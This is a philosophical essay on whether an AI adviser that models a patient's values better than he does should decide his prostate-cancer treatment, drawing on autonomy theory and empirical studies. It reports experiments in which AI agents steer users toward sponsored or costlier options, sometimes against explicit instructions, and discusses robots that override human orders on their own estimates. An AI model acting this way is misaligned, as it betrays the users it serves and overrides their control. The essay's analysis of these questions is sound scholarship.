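The experiments covered very different tasks, all of them scored, and a choice about one's own prostate has no score, so it would be a mistake to apply the 0.54 to our man. Still, he would have to discount his feelings about his own body by four fifths, and I know of no reason to expect frightened people to do that.

 

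Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both judged the whole task. This exploratory finding mildly supports dividing the work between adviser and advised, but it doesn't indicate which part each should handle.

### When the AI has left something out

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much she cares about each feature of an outcome, then either obeys or does what it calculates to be best for her. The value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features, much like the sum in the prostate example.

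"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot acting on its best estimate of what a person wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys her, and that full obedience is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. A robot that learns her true preferences eventually follows her orders only when they are right. Its long-run advantage over an obedient robot is larger when her orders are erratic, but it also learns more slowly, because erratic orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

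These proofs assume that the robot's list of features includes everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some features out in simulations, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than if it had just followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did far less harm. The robot became more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

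Suppose the man cares for a wife with dementia and dreads the weeks after surgery when he couldn't lift her. The AI's model has weights for cancer, continence and sex, but nothing about her. Suppose also that considerations like this, that he feels but the model omits, account for half of the variation in how much better one treatment is than the other. Everything else is as before.

| Who decides | Gain if the model is complete | Gain if it omits half of what matters |
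|---|---|---|
| The man | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| The AI | 0.357 | 0.230 |
| The AI, weighing his report as its own figures recommend | 0.364 | 0.270 |

The man now does better by deciding for himself, even if the AI takes his report into account. The AI could not detect this from its own figures, because it would treat his worry about his wife as random error and calculate that he would gain only 0.141 by deciding for himself, half the true amount. A smaller omission can also matter, since an AI acting alone loses its advantage over him once the things it leaves out account for about 32% of the variation.

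### Errors nobody has found

Someone who accepts premise 5 can therefore still defend deference on practical grounds, first because of the risk of a mistake like this one. If the designers knew that the model left out his wife, they could add her. But they can't allow for an omission they haven't noticed, and the model may still appear to work well. The digital twins accepted a risky vaccine far more readily than the people they imitated, with no sign that anything was missing.

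Making the AI less sure of itself is only a partial remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. Neth adds that when people's answers can mislead, whether an AI heeds those answers depends on its initial assumptions about their preferences, and designers will probably find those assumptions as hard to get right as the preferences themselves.

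Better measurement would considerably weaken this reason for deference. Designers can give a model thousands of features, and the simulations suggest that including too many is safer than including too few. An AI could also ask the man what else is on his mind. Milli and colleagues tested another safeguard, in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether it would have chosen the same action after hearing the order. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

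A trial period works for decisions that a person makes often, such as which emails to answer first. The man in our example will decide about his prostate only once. He could work through invented cases instead, but their writers will tend to include only the features they have already thought of. His wife's diagnosis may also be more recent than anything in the AI's data. So the risk of unknown error falls fastest for routine choices, and more slowly for rare ones and for people whose circumstances have just changed.

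This is also an argument for caution more than for letting him decide. Neth worries most about irreversible mistakes. A man who starts with monitoring can usually have surgery later, but removing his prostate is permanent. If the AI may be badly wrong, that is a reason to lean toward monitoring, whoever decides. The man also has undiscovered errors of his own, like the healthy people who misjudged life on dialysis. The AI's errors are a reason to leave the choice to him only if they are likely to be worse than his.

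### Checking the model without him

Suppose the figure of 0.5 for the AI's errors comes from its makers, but the true figure may be 2. If it is 2, the AI's expected gain falls to 0.178, far below the man's 0.282. He should hand over the decision only if he is at least 58% sure that the makers are right.

All the available tests of a model depend on somebody's own judgment, and even the robot's trial period depends on the person's orders. A model must therefore pass a test against the person's judgment before it replaces that judgment, and if the person stops judging for himself, nobody will find out when the model goes wrong.

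His approval of the AI's advice is a poor substitute. In an experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20 and 45%, and experience protected them only in part. If wrong suggestions can sway specialists reading a scan, a patient who agrees that he doesn't really mind pads may just be deferring to the AI.

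Researchers could test the model on several hundred other men with early prostate cancer and see whether its predictions came closer than the men's first choices to what they wanted on reflection. If the predictions were clearly closer, a man with the same disease would have decent grounds to trust the model without testing it himself, just as a patient trusts a thermometer without checking it against his own sense of being feverish.

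This reply mostly succeeds, because verifying the model requires only some people's judgment some of the time, not a final say for everyone. However, a model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about unusual men, and the man in question may be unusual without knowing it. Testing also requires people who still make up their own minds, so if everyone came to rely on such systems, a regulator would have to arrange for some patients to decide unaided. But researchers could use those patients' judgments to check the model and still conclude that its predictions should take precedence in other cases.

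### Whose interests the model serves

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that the AI aims at the man's good but can be mistaken about it. Economists often make the same assumption about policymakers. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a study of when people with power over others' choices leave them free to choose, instead allows the person in charge to have preferences of their own, as a company that sells an AI adviser plainly does.

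Suppose a hospital group that earns more from operations than from blood tests pays for the AI, and the AI is biased toward surgery as a result. In the worked example, surgery is the better treatment for half of the men. If the AI recommends it to three men in four, its expected gain drops to 0.284, and the men would do about as well deciding for themselves, even though the AI could still have a more accurate picture of their values than they do.

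Experiments show that commercial instructions can easily bias a language model's recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights, with a background instruction that encouraged but did not require them to favor sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The rates ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%).

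In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) gave 13 AI agents access to users' emails and personal profiles and had them choose flights, health insurance and graduate programs. Eight of them systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for others who made the same request, though no one had told them to. Some agents kept doing this even when the user had told them to find the cheapest option, which weakens the defense that they were making a good prediction because richer people often do prefer better flights. The larger models were no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. Mireshghallah calls the problem "adversarial delegation", in which the personal information that makes an agent useful also enables it to act against the user.

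*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which having the final say gave people little protection from steering. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. Of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. Fewer than one in four of those who talked to the chatbot noticed any steering. Most readers who had preferred their book to a dollar in cash still did after learning what had happened.

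A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to distrust a biased adviser in any role. It is a reason to leave the decision to the man only to the extent that he can resist the bias, for instance by consulting a second system or refusing to act.

Users can sometimes remove the bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that adding a request of about twenty words eliminated the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the products would harm the user, as predatory loans would. Labels seem to help less. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers about the promotion and marked the books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

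That result counts against relying on disclosure. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would require a chatbot with a conflict of interest to at least disclose it, and proposes treating such systems as fiduciaries, who, like trustees, must legally put another person's interests first. This fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. Users also can't rely on the older law of agency, which requires a human agent to be loyal to the person he acts for. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that an AI agent is a tool and "not the common law agent" of its developer or its user.

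*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would place the duty on developers instead. A developer who profits from keeping users engaged and controls how the system responds to them would be in breach even if no user was harmed. Developers would have to keep commercial pressure out of decisions that affect users. This looks more promising than a label because it removes the motive for steering users and doesn't depend on them to notice the steering. Testers have also begun to measure loyalty directly. Loyal Agent Evals includes 40 scenarios in which an AI agent acts for a consumer.

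Rules like these would be easier to enforce for flights than for values, because anyone can see that the sponsored flight costs more. The choice between surgery and monitoring depended on whether the man thought the spread of his cancer was more than about 2.8 times as bad as needing pads. A seller who wanted more operations would only have to make the model output 3 when the true figure was 2.5. If the man protested that he minded pads more than the model estimated, the seller could reply that the system knows his values better than he does, and count the protest as one of his errors. Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly audit a conversational system without access to its objectives and logs, so a regulator would need the power to demand both.

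*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) also calls for legal safeguards against self-interested or manipulative AI advisers, and governments could in principle provide them. Suppose they do, and independent trials on men like the one in our example show that the system predicts their considered choices better than they do. He would then have little reason, as far as outcomes go, to overrule it. He could still object that it's his body, but that objection doesn't depend on who would choose better.

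## The right to decide without knowing best

The man could admit that the AI system would choose better for him and still insist that the choice is his. People accept claims like this from one another all the time. Suppose his friends had warned him against the woman he married and turned out to be correct. They would still have had no right to stop the wedding. Perhaps he has a similar right to decide about his own prostate. If so, we should be able to say what the right consists of and why anyone should respect it when it predictably leaves him worse off.

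### Being given the right thing and choosing it

Autonomy can mean *authenticity* or *sovereignty*. A choice is authentic when it fits the person's own values, whoever makes it. It is sovereign when the person makes it, whether or not it fits their values. The two usually go together, so people seldom need to distinguish them.

Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, uses an example to distinguish sovereignty from authenticity, which he calls "non-alienation". He is committed to a diet because he wants to stay healthy and be around for the people he loves, but he gives in when a fancy dessert arrives. Nobody forced him, so he was sovereign, yet he acted against what he cares about most. If his son takes the plate away, what Enoch eats fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the last word about it.

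An AI that arranged the right treatment for the man would be doing what the son did. If its model of him were accurate, it could choose a treatment that fit his values without involving him, perhaps one that fit better than what he would pick in a panic. But this would not make him sovereign, however accurate the model, because sovereignty requires that he decide.

Enoch thinks that full autonomy also requires a link between sovereignty and authenticity. He imagines that he keeps kosher but is weak about bacon, and that a cafeteria owner moves the bacon away from eye level because people tend to take whatever is there. Enoch can still take the bacon but leaves with a kosher lunch, so he keeps both his sovereignty and his authenticity. But his lunch is kosher largely because of where the owner put the bacon. Enoch compares this to an archer who shoots with skill but hits the bullseye by luck.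 A hospital that booked our man in for the AI's choice and let him cancel would deprive him of a similar link, though it is hard to believe he would lose much if the hospital told him plainly and he could cancel with one phone call.

For most of his discussion, Enoch treats autonomy as a value, one of the things that make a life go well, so it can be weighed against other values. In the earlier worked example, the man could expect to gain 0.282 by deciding for himself and 0.357 by letting the AI decide. If having the last word is worth another 0.1 to him, he does better to decide for himself, with 0.382 against 0.357. But he could expect to gain 0.399 by letting a perfect judge decide, so with a good enough AI he would again do better to hand over the decision. The AI would presumably also estimate how much having the last word is worth to him.

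Bromwich and Millum (2026) argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that directing one's own life is good for a person, but is only one part of their well-being and can be outweighed by other parts. A paternalist who cares about the person's well-being has already counted the good of self-direction. So if the man has a right to decide even when deciding for himself would leave him worse off overall, that right must rest on something other than his well-being.

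### Why respect a decision that looks wrong

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why we should ever respect a person's decision when we think it is against their interests. He compared two answers, first in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) and then in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993).

On the *evidentiary view*, we should respect people's decisions because each person generally knows their own interests better than anyone else does. When we think we know better, we are usually wrong, so people do better in the long run if we never interfere. This view turns premise 3 into a policy, and the policy would no longer be justified for an adviser with a proven record of knowing better.

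Dworkin rejected the evidentiary view for reasons unrelated to machines. We let people smoke even when they agree that smoking is bad for them and wish they didn't do it. We also let a patient refuse treatment he needs so that somebody else can have it. Neither is doing what he thinks is best for himself, so we can't be deferring to his judgment of what is best for him. The smoker is the better example because the patient is still acting on his values, in the broad sense of what matters to him. An accurate model of those values would predict the patient's refusal and recommend that the doctor accept it. The smoker is, by his own account, acting against his values, and most people still think he may smoke.

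Dworkin preferred the *integrity view*, on which autonomy makes each of us responsible for shaping our own life according to our own character and convictions. Autonomy lets us lead our lives "rather than being led along them". On this view, the capacity to do this deserves protection, and people who have it are free to waste it. The smoker keeps his right because he is able to live by his own convictions, even if he isn't doing so now.

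Dworkin thought the capacity mattered mainly because it could give a life some overall coherence, and an AI with an accurate model of our man might give him a more coherent life than he would manage alone. But Dworkin also wanted the person to make that life himself, rather than have others make one for him that they found consistent with his character. He insisted on this when he discussed patients with dementia. Judges had authorized decisions by asking what the patient would probably have wanted, and in one case the family argued that a man who had loved physical activity would not want to live without it. Dworkin thought such guesses could help show what was in a patient's interests, but could not replace the patient's autonomy, which required a decision he had actually made. An AI working from years of our man's messages would have much better evidence than those families had, but it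 would still be making the life for him.

### Two patients who refuse the same operation

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, shows that a doctor can do what a patient wants, because the patient wants it, and still fail to respect him. In Groll's example, Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. The operation to insert it has small risks and large benefits. Bob understands all this and refuses, because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that Bob's doctor should leave the tube out, though she may try to change his mind.

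Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly. But he is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and doesn't grasp the risks and benefits. He has never had the capacity to make such decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions. His surrogate has to decide, and she may well decide against the tube, since forcing it on him could do more harm than good. Groll also thinks even a patient like Carl may be better off for having some say in how his life goes.

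Bob's doctor and Carl's surrogate could both say, "He needs the tube, but he won't be getting it, because he doesn't want it," and mean different things. The surrogate has asked what is good for Carl and found that his refusal outweighs the other considerations. Groll calls a person's will *substantially decisive* when it settles the matter in this way. Bob's refusal is *structurally decisive*. It makes the doctor's thoughts about what would be good for Bob irrelevant to what she should do, rather than outweighing them, as an order from someone with the authority to give it would.

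Groll then imagines a doctor who treats Bob as the surrogate treats Carl. She considers Bob's refusal, concludes that on balance he is better off having his way, and tells him that she has decided against the operation because he doesn't want it. Bob is annoyed and replies, "It was not your decision to make!" His complaint is fair, even though she did exactly what he asked because he asked.

Bob doesn't get the tube either way, but the complaint would matter if the doctor learned something new. Suppose she reads that most patients who refuse feeding tubes and receive them anyway are soon glad to have them. If Bob's refusal was only one consideration in her decision, she now has a reason to reconsider, whereas if it was an order, she has at most a reason to tell him what she read.

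Groll has in mind a doctor who counts Bob's will as *part* of his good. Counting it as *evidence* of his good would make no difference here, since either way its weight depends on how well he would fare. The robot in the off-switch game treated its human's will this way, so it had less reason to wait for her as it grew more certain. Groll contrasts evidence with orders. An expert's word gives people no reason to believe a claim they know is false, but they may still have a reason to obey an order they know will do no good.

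There is something uncomfortable about a doctor setting aside whether her patient will live. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, rejects the whole strategy of explaining what is wrong with paternalism by excluding the person's well-being from the reasons for acting. Groll's version is easier to accept if the exclusion is narrow. Bob's doctor can still worry about him and keep arguing with him, as long as she doesn't treat her worry as a reason to operate.

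### Personal sovereignty

Groll describes how a right like Bob's works, but this leaves open where the right comes from. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg suggests that a person has the final say within a personal domain, as a state does within its territory. The domain includes a person's body, privacy and property, and at least the large decisions about how to live. Feinberg sets its limits roughly as Mill did, by asking whether a decision mainly affects the person who makes it. Decisions about operations on one's own body fall well within the domain.

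Sovereignty of this kind does not come in degrees. One foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, as does a squadron of jets over its capital, though the jets are far more serious. It would be absurd for one country to send troops into another because it was neglecting its own culture. Feinberg likewise concluded that others should not intervene when a bachelor drinks himself into a stupor every evening but gets up in time for work.

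He also set out four ways in which a person's right to decide might relate to what is good for them. These have very different implications if an AI would choose better for the man than he would for himself.

| How the right relates to the man's good | What follows if the AI would choose better |
|---|---|
| He has the right only because, and as far as, using it is good for him | He has no right to decide in this case |
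| Overruling him always does him more harm than it prevents | The AI can't improve things by overruling him, even if it would choose better |
| The right is basic and doesn't depend on his good | He still decides |
| The right and his good both count, and neither comes first | Someone has to weigh them against each other |

Feinberg thought that Mill mostly treated the right to decide as a means to people's good, though Mill was sometimes drawn to the claim that interference always does more harm than it prevents. Mill showed that overruling someone always does them some harm, and usually more than it prevents, but he could not show that it does more in every case. Feinberg himself held that the right is basic. In his view, a person must be the one to decide whether to put his life at risk only because that life "belongs to him and to no one else".

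Feinberg admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that readers would have to see whether it matched their own attitudes, particularly toward themselves. But the comparison with countries shows how odd premise 5 is. A polling firm that forecast every election perfectly would not gain the right to appoint the winner. The political philosopher David Estlund made much the same point in *Democratic Authority* (2008), which argues against rule by the wise. Someone may be right about what the country should do, but it takes a further argument to show that this makes him the boss. Estlund calls skipping that argument the expert/boss fallacy.

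Premise 5 relies on that leap, which is harmless as long as the man is the best judge of his own values. Estlund's point shows that an AI can't gain a right to decide just by being correct, but it doesn't establish that the man has that right.

### Intrusion and insult

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of what it implies about the person subjected to it. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, draws on two of them, Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong. Shiffrin describes paternalism as an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency. The paternalist takes over a matter that was the other person's to handle because she thinks she knows better or could handle it better. Quong emphasizes the negative judgment about the other person's abilities. As Turner explains in *Paternalism at a Distance*, Quong thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong because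 it denies the person's status as a free and equal citizen by treating them as unable to advance their own interests effectively.

The insult is easy to feel when one adult manages another. A wife who secretly cancels her husband's steak order because he always regrets it implies something insulting about him, even if she is right. It is less clear that the man in our case should feel insulted if a machine that outperformed everybody in a careful trial also outperforms him. People don't mind that a calculator is better at long division. The judgment that the machine does better would be true, it would apply as much to the surgeon and the hospital's directors as to him, and the machine wouldn't be looking down on anyone. Enoch rejects Quong's approach to paternalism altogether. If the insult were the whole problem, the problem would shrink as the model improved.

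Cholbi regards intrusion as the more basic of the two, and thinks that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency. The man could agree that the AI is the better judge and still object to its taking over. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* defends a right of this sort. According to that paper, Groll's account gives a competent adult the right to be the only one who acts solely for his own good. The paper instead proposes a right against other people "taking over" matters within his own sphere.

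The second formulation suits AI systems better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A hospital might stop asking patients what they want because the predictor is quicker, without intending to do them good. That would not be paternalism on Groll's definition, but the hospital would still have taken over decisions that were the patients' to make. Such a decision remains open until the patient makes it, even if others can predict what it will be.

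### A predictor that never asks

A thought experiment can separate this right from any worry about mistakes. Suppose Bob's hospital has a predictor that is always correct about what a patient would choose, and the staff act on its predictions without speaking to the patient. Bob would have refused a feeding tube, so nobody offers him one, and he dies without learning that an operation could have kept him alive. The patient in the next bed would have agreed to a tube, and she wakes up with one in her stomach.

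Most people would be appalled by this hospital, even though both patients got what they would have chosen. The evidentiary view gives neither patient grounds for complaint, and an advocate of authenticity could hardly object either. Groll's account explains the reaction. The doctor couldn't treat Bob's will about the tube as structurally decisive, because he never had the chance to form one. She could follow only a forecast of what he would have said. Groll gives the example of Sabina, who pays off her friend Ernest's debts behind his back. She isn't acting against his wishes, because it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, but she is plainly being paternalistic.

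The woman with the tube has another complaint, because consent not only reveals what a patient wants but also changes what other people are allowed to do to her. In Bromwich and Millum's terms, a patient who consents gives up a claim against the surgeon, and the claim stands until she does. Correctly predicting that she would consent doesn't give the surgeon permission to cut, just as correctly predicting that a man would sell his house doesn't make the house yours.

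Doctors already act on predictions when they can't ask the patient. They treat a man who arrives unconscious and bleeding as they suppose he would wish, and nobody thinks this disrespects him. But Bob was awake, and a doctor could have walked down the corridor to ask him. It also matters what the decision is about. Groll suggests that we buy presents for our friends with their tacit permission, which they can withdraw if they hate what we buy. Bob would probably give the same kind of permission to a system that guessed which pillow he liked, and would find it tiresome to be asked, but he would be very unlikely to extend that permission to a decision about whether he lives.

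Asking Bob would not have changed what happened with the feeding tube, so a skeptic can still say that his loss is rather small. But it might have changed what else he did with the news, such as whether he called his sister.

### A predictor of what he will think later

The hospital could instead have a machine that picks whatever Bob will later endorse. Bob refuses the tube today, but the machine correctly predicts that if the doctors insert it anyway, he will be thankful within six months. May they insert it?

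Feinberg, who defends personal sovereignty, can't appeal to a person's later approval to justify interfering with a voluntary choice. Arneson explains why in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Suppose that young people take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough, no one may stop them for the sake of what they will think at sixty, because the person choosing has authority over their later self. Arneson rejects this view, but he is right about what it implies.

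Dworkin gives a contrasting example. A Jehovah's Witness has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later weakens and asks for one. After an accident he needs blood to survive, finds that he wants to live, and pleads for it. He is competent, and the doctors are confident that tomorrow he will be appalled at what he did. Dworkin thinks they should give him the blood because he is still in charge of his life, even though everything they know about his values, before and after the plea, weighs against it. If the accident had also deranged him, Dworkin would have them withhold the blood, because a deranged man's plea doesn't cancel the decision he made when he was competent.

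This case seems to clearly favor sovereignty over authenticity, partly because most readers want the man to live. The answer feels less certain when the details are reversed. A woman who has always accepted transfusions suddenly converts, refuses blood, and would give up her new faith within the week if she survived. Anyone who thinks sovereignty settles the Witness's case should let her die. Many doctors would, since the law would require it if she had capacity, but few would feel as sure that they had done right.

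Later approval also supports the machine less than it seems to, because a treatment can produce the attitude that is supposed to justify it. Bob might be thankful only because he had got used to the tube, as patients get used to dialysis.

Our man has time, which makes his case easier than Bob's. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson describes it, a choice is less than fully voluntary if it rests on a factual mistake or comes from someone too upset to think clearly. The graver and more permanent the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be to deserve protection. Suppose our man demands surgery an hour after hearing the word "cancer", and the AI predicts that he will favor monitoring by the end of the month. On this view, the surgeon could make him wait. But if the month passed and the man, now calm and well informed, still wanted the operation, she could not go by the AI's prediction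 instead.

### Keeping a right that makes people worse off

Critics can best challenge this right by asking why anyone should want it. It does nothing for the man in our example if he would have chosen well anyway, and if he chooses badly, it protects a result that he himself would call worse. The philosopher Sarah Conly presses this challenge in *Against Autonomy* (2013), a defense of coercive paternalism. She argues that people reliably make mistakes about how to reach their own goals, that information and gentle nudges often don't help, and that governments should sometimes stop them, for example by banning cigarettes. The bans should serve people's own long-term aims, not aims chosen by officials, and they should do more good than harm. She doesn't think this is disrespectful, because everyone has these weaknesses, legislators included, and the bans treat people as they really are.

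Conly was writing about laws that apply to everybody. A common objection is that people differ, so a rule that serves most people's goals will frustrate other people's. An accurate model of each individual would considerably weaken that objection and widen the range of mistakes she could hope to correct. For example, a man who thinks the spread of his cancer would be four times as bad as needing incontinence pads, but refuses surgery because he is frightened of hospitals, has arguably made a mistake about how to reach his own goals.

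Arneson adds that no sensible person treats a right as absolute. Even the right not to be killed matters little to someone who has fallen from a high building and will hit the ground in two seconds. Paternalistic interference also varies in how much it restricts freedom. A seat-belt law barely limits a driver's control over his life, while a religious government that dictates every important choice destroys it. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to refuse to interfere when doing so would benefit someone enormously and barely affect his freedom.

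Defenders of the right mostly concede that it has limits. Bromwich and Millum allow that a minor interference could be justified if it prevented a very grave harm, and Cholbi regards paternalism as a powerful but not decisive objection to an act. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, likewise thinks an argument from autonomy is compatible with weak interventions of strictly limited scope. A right with a threshold still differs from a value to be weighed against others, because below the threshold the person's good doesn't count as a reason to overrule him at all.

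Our man is well below it. On the ProtecT figures, surgery prevents cancer from spreading in about 5 men in 100. To impose it, someone would have to anesthetize a man who had said no and remove part of his body. In the earlier calculation, the AI overruled 22 men in every 100, mostly to their benefit. Neither treatment was better overall, so about 11 of the 22 would have wanted monitoring but been forced to have surgery, and the other 11 would have wanted surgery but been denied it. On Groll's account, these two groups differ slightly. A patient can always refuse an operation, but he can't always demand one, because the surgeon may have her own reasons to decline. He can still demand that she not turn him away *solely* for his own good.

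Bob's case is a harder test of the threshold, because a small operation would save his life. If Arneson's reasoning ever justifies overruling a competent patient, it should do so here, yet Groll can assume that everyone will side with Bob. Either nearly everyone is wrong about Bob, or the threshold is very high for decisions about a person's own body.

None of this explains why the right should hold below the threshold. Groll asks why we shouldn't step in when someone is going to choose badly and we are justified in believing it. He calls this a hard question, says that an answer would need an account of what is valuable about autonomy, and leaves it unanswered. One traditional answer is that a strict rule against interference does more good in the long run than case-by-case judgment. Bromwich and Millum doubt this, because it is sometimes very clear that a person is making a bad decision.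 A reliable model would make such cases easier to find.

Bromwich and Millum offer a different answer, based on responsibility. If the patient understands what he is refusing and refuses it voluntarily, he accepts the consequences and takes responsibility for his own well-being. The harm he risks then gives the surgeon much less reason to interfere, or none. This explains why a surgeon who let him go home would have done nothing wrong. It is less clear that this shows she would wrong him by interfering. If a friend is about to ruin himself and says that he accepts the consequences, we still have a reason to care what happens to him. Bromwich and Millum need the further claim that caring about him no longer entitles us to take over, and that claim relies on something close to Feinberg's idea that his life belongs to him.

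So the defense of the right ultimately rests on a claim that can't be supported by further argument, as Feinberg acknowledged. The critics' position does too. Conly and Arneson assume that what happens to a person ultimately matters more than who decides it, and someone who doesn't already share that assumption needn't accept it just because the predictions have improved.

### Who has the right

If the right doesn't depend on knowing best, it must depend on something else that Bob has and Carl lacks. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, that is mental capacity, which the Act presumes adults have. A person lacks it only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. Nobody is to be treated as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision",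 so a man with capacity may refuse surgery for a poor reason.

Bromwich and Millum argue that competence, their word for capacity, consists of two rights with different foundations. One is the power to change what others may do, above all by giving consent. To have this power, a person need only be able to value things, which means stably caring about something and taking it as a reason to act. The other is the claim against paternalistic interference. To have this claim, a person must be able to take responsibility for the decision, which means being able to understand the information, see how it applies to them, and reason from it in light of their values.

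Bromwich and Millum give the example of Medhi, who has moderate dementia and has given blood for years. He takes pride in helping others, but he can't remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma long enough to compare them. A strict test of capacity would stop him from consenting even to give blood, which seems wrong. On their account he can consent, and nobody has a good reason to interfere. Medhi also has leukemia, and he might agree to join an early drug trial because he is convinced, despite repeated explanations, that the drug will cure him. He can consent to that too, but he can't take responsibility for the decision, so someone else may step in to protect him.

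The man has both rights. He can read a table of results, apply it to himself and explain what he is afraid of. An AI that did these things better would not make him less able to do them. Capacity is a minimum standard, whereas premise 5 makes the right depend on how well he chooses compared with others. If a better chooser were enough to remove the right, few people would have had it even before AI, since most of us know somebody who would sometimes choose better for us than we do.

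A paternalist could try to bring back the question of who knows best by raising the standard for capacity. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that the more harm a patient's choice is likely to do, the more capacity he should need to make it. With an accurate AI, this rule would be dangerous. The AI could predict that refusing surgery would be very bad for the patient, and that prediction would increase the capacity he needed to refuse. Bromwich and Millum object that a decision isn't harder to make just because more depends on it. They describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She easily understands that the operation will probably save her life, but she can't follow the arguments for and against an extra X-ray, which carries almost no risk. Buchanan and Brock's rule could let her decide about the X-ray but not about the operation.

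English practice leaves less room to challenge a patient's decision. Under the official guidance on the Mental Capacity Act, a decision may call for a closer look if it is obviously irrational or out of character. An AI that knew the patient well could be very good at noticing when he was acting out of character. Its warning would give the surgeon reason to check that he understood what he was choosing. If he did, the decision would remain his under the Act.

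## How making a choice can form a person's values

The man would have a right to decide even if he had settled all his values years ago and an AI had them on file. Another defense of deferring to him is that he has not settled them all. The AI system was supposed to estimate how bad he thinks it would be for his cancer to spread, compared with needing pads, but there may be no such figure until he forms one by deciding. If so, better data could not make the AI's estimate accurate.

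That argument is incomplete, because things that don't exist yet can still be predicted, as forecasters predict tomorrow's rain well. Anyone who thinks that choosing forms values must explain why a forecast of the man's choice couldn't replace the choice itself. Philosophers have given three different explanations. The first concerns what people do when they ask themselves what they want. The second applies only where reasons fail to rank the options or where the choice will change the chooser. The third concerns the worth of choosing, whatever the outcome.

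### Making up one's mind

If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than search your mind for a belief about rain. People often answer questions about what they want in the same way. A woman who wonders whether she wants to move to the coast thinks about the sea, the damp and the distance from her friends. She answers the question by making up her mind, and she may end up wanting something she didn't want when she started.

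In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, the philosopher Richard Moran responds to critics who ask what is wrong with weighing the evidence about oneself as a spectator would. Moran accepts that people sometimes have no alternative. A man may have to work out from his own behavior that he resents his brother, or find that he fears something he knows is harmless. But someone who could learn what he thought only in this way would be a stranger to himself, however accurate he was. Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sworn to stop. The gambler's record suggests that he will soon gamble again, and he would be foolish to ignore it. But if he treats the question of whether he will gamble purely as a matter for forecasting, he is no longer deciding whether to do it.

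Suppose the AI tells the man that there is a 95% chance he will choose monitoring. This is a fact about him, and it doesn't make monitoring any better. He could take it as a tip, but if he can't see why monitoring is better, he hasn't concluded anything and would be living by a conclusion he only expects to reach. This is true even if the system can foresee what he would conclude after a month of thought, and has arguably saved him the month. A chess engine can similarly save a player an hour by showing him the move he would have found, but the player can win with that move without understanding why it is good.

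In *Listening to algorithms*, Doyle (2024) tries to explain why it seems out of place to hand an inquiry into one's own mind to AI. Doyle compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law, since in both cases people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. A defendant might protest that the court should judge him for what he did, not for what people like him do. Doyle thinks *agentialism* accounts for this feeling. As *More than Just a Passing Cognitive Show* (2022) explains, agentialists hold that in the central cases people must exercise their reason to know what they believe, want and intend. Their opponents, the empiricists, hold that ordinary evidence is always enough. The courtroom comparison fits a predictor that uses age and sex better than one that has learned from a person's own letters. Still, even if a system had read every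 letter that person ever wrote, he could tell it that he has changed his mind without disputing its evidence.

Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, argues that algorithms can know more about people than people know about themselves, but that this knowledge is never better than self-understanding because it is of a different kind. On this account, people care about what happens to them and interpret it as they go along, while data processing involves neither. Razinsky adds that failing to know ourselves is part of being a person, so a perfect description that bypassed our blind spots would not be knowledge of us. This seems too strong. If a friend notices that a man is terrified while he insists that he is fine, she knows something about him that he doesn't, and it would be strange to say that she knows him less well for it.

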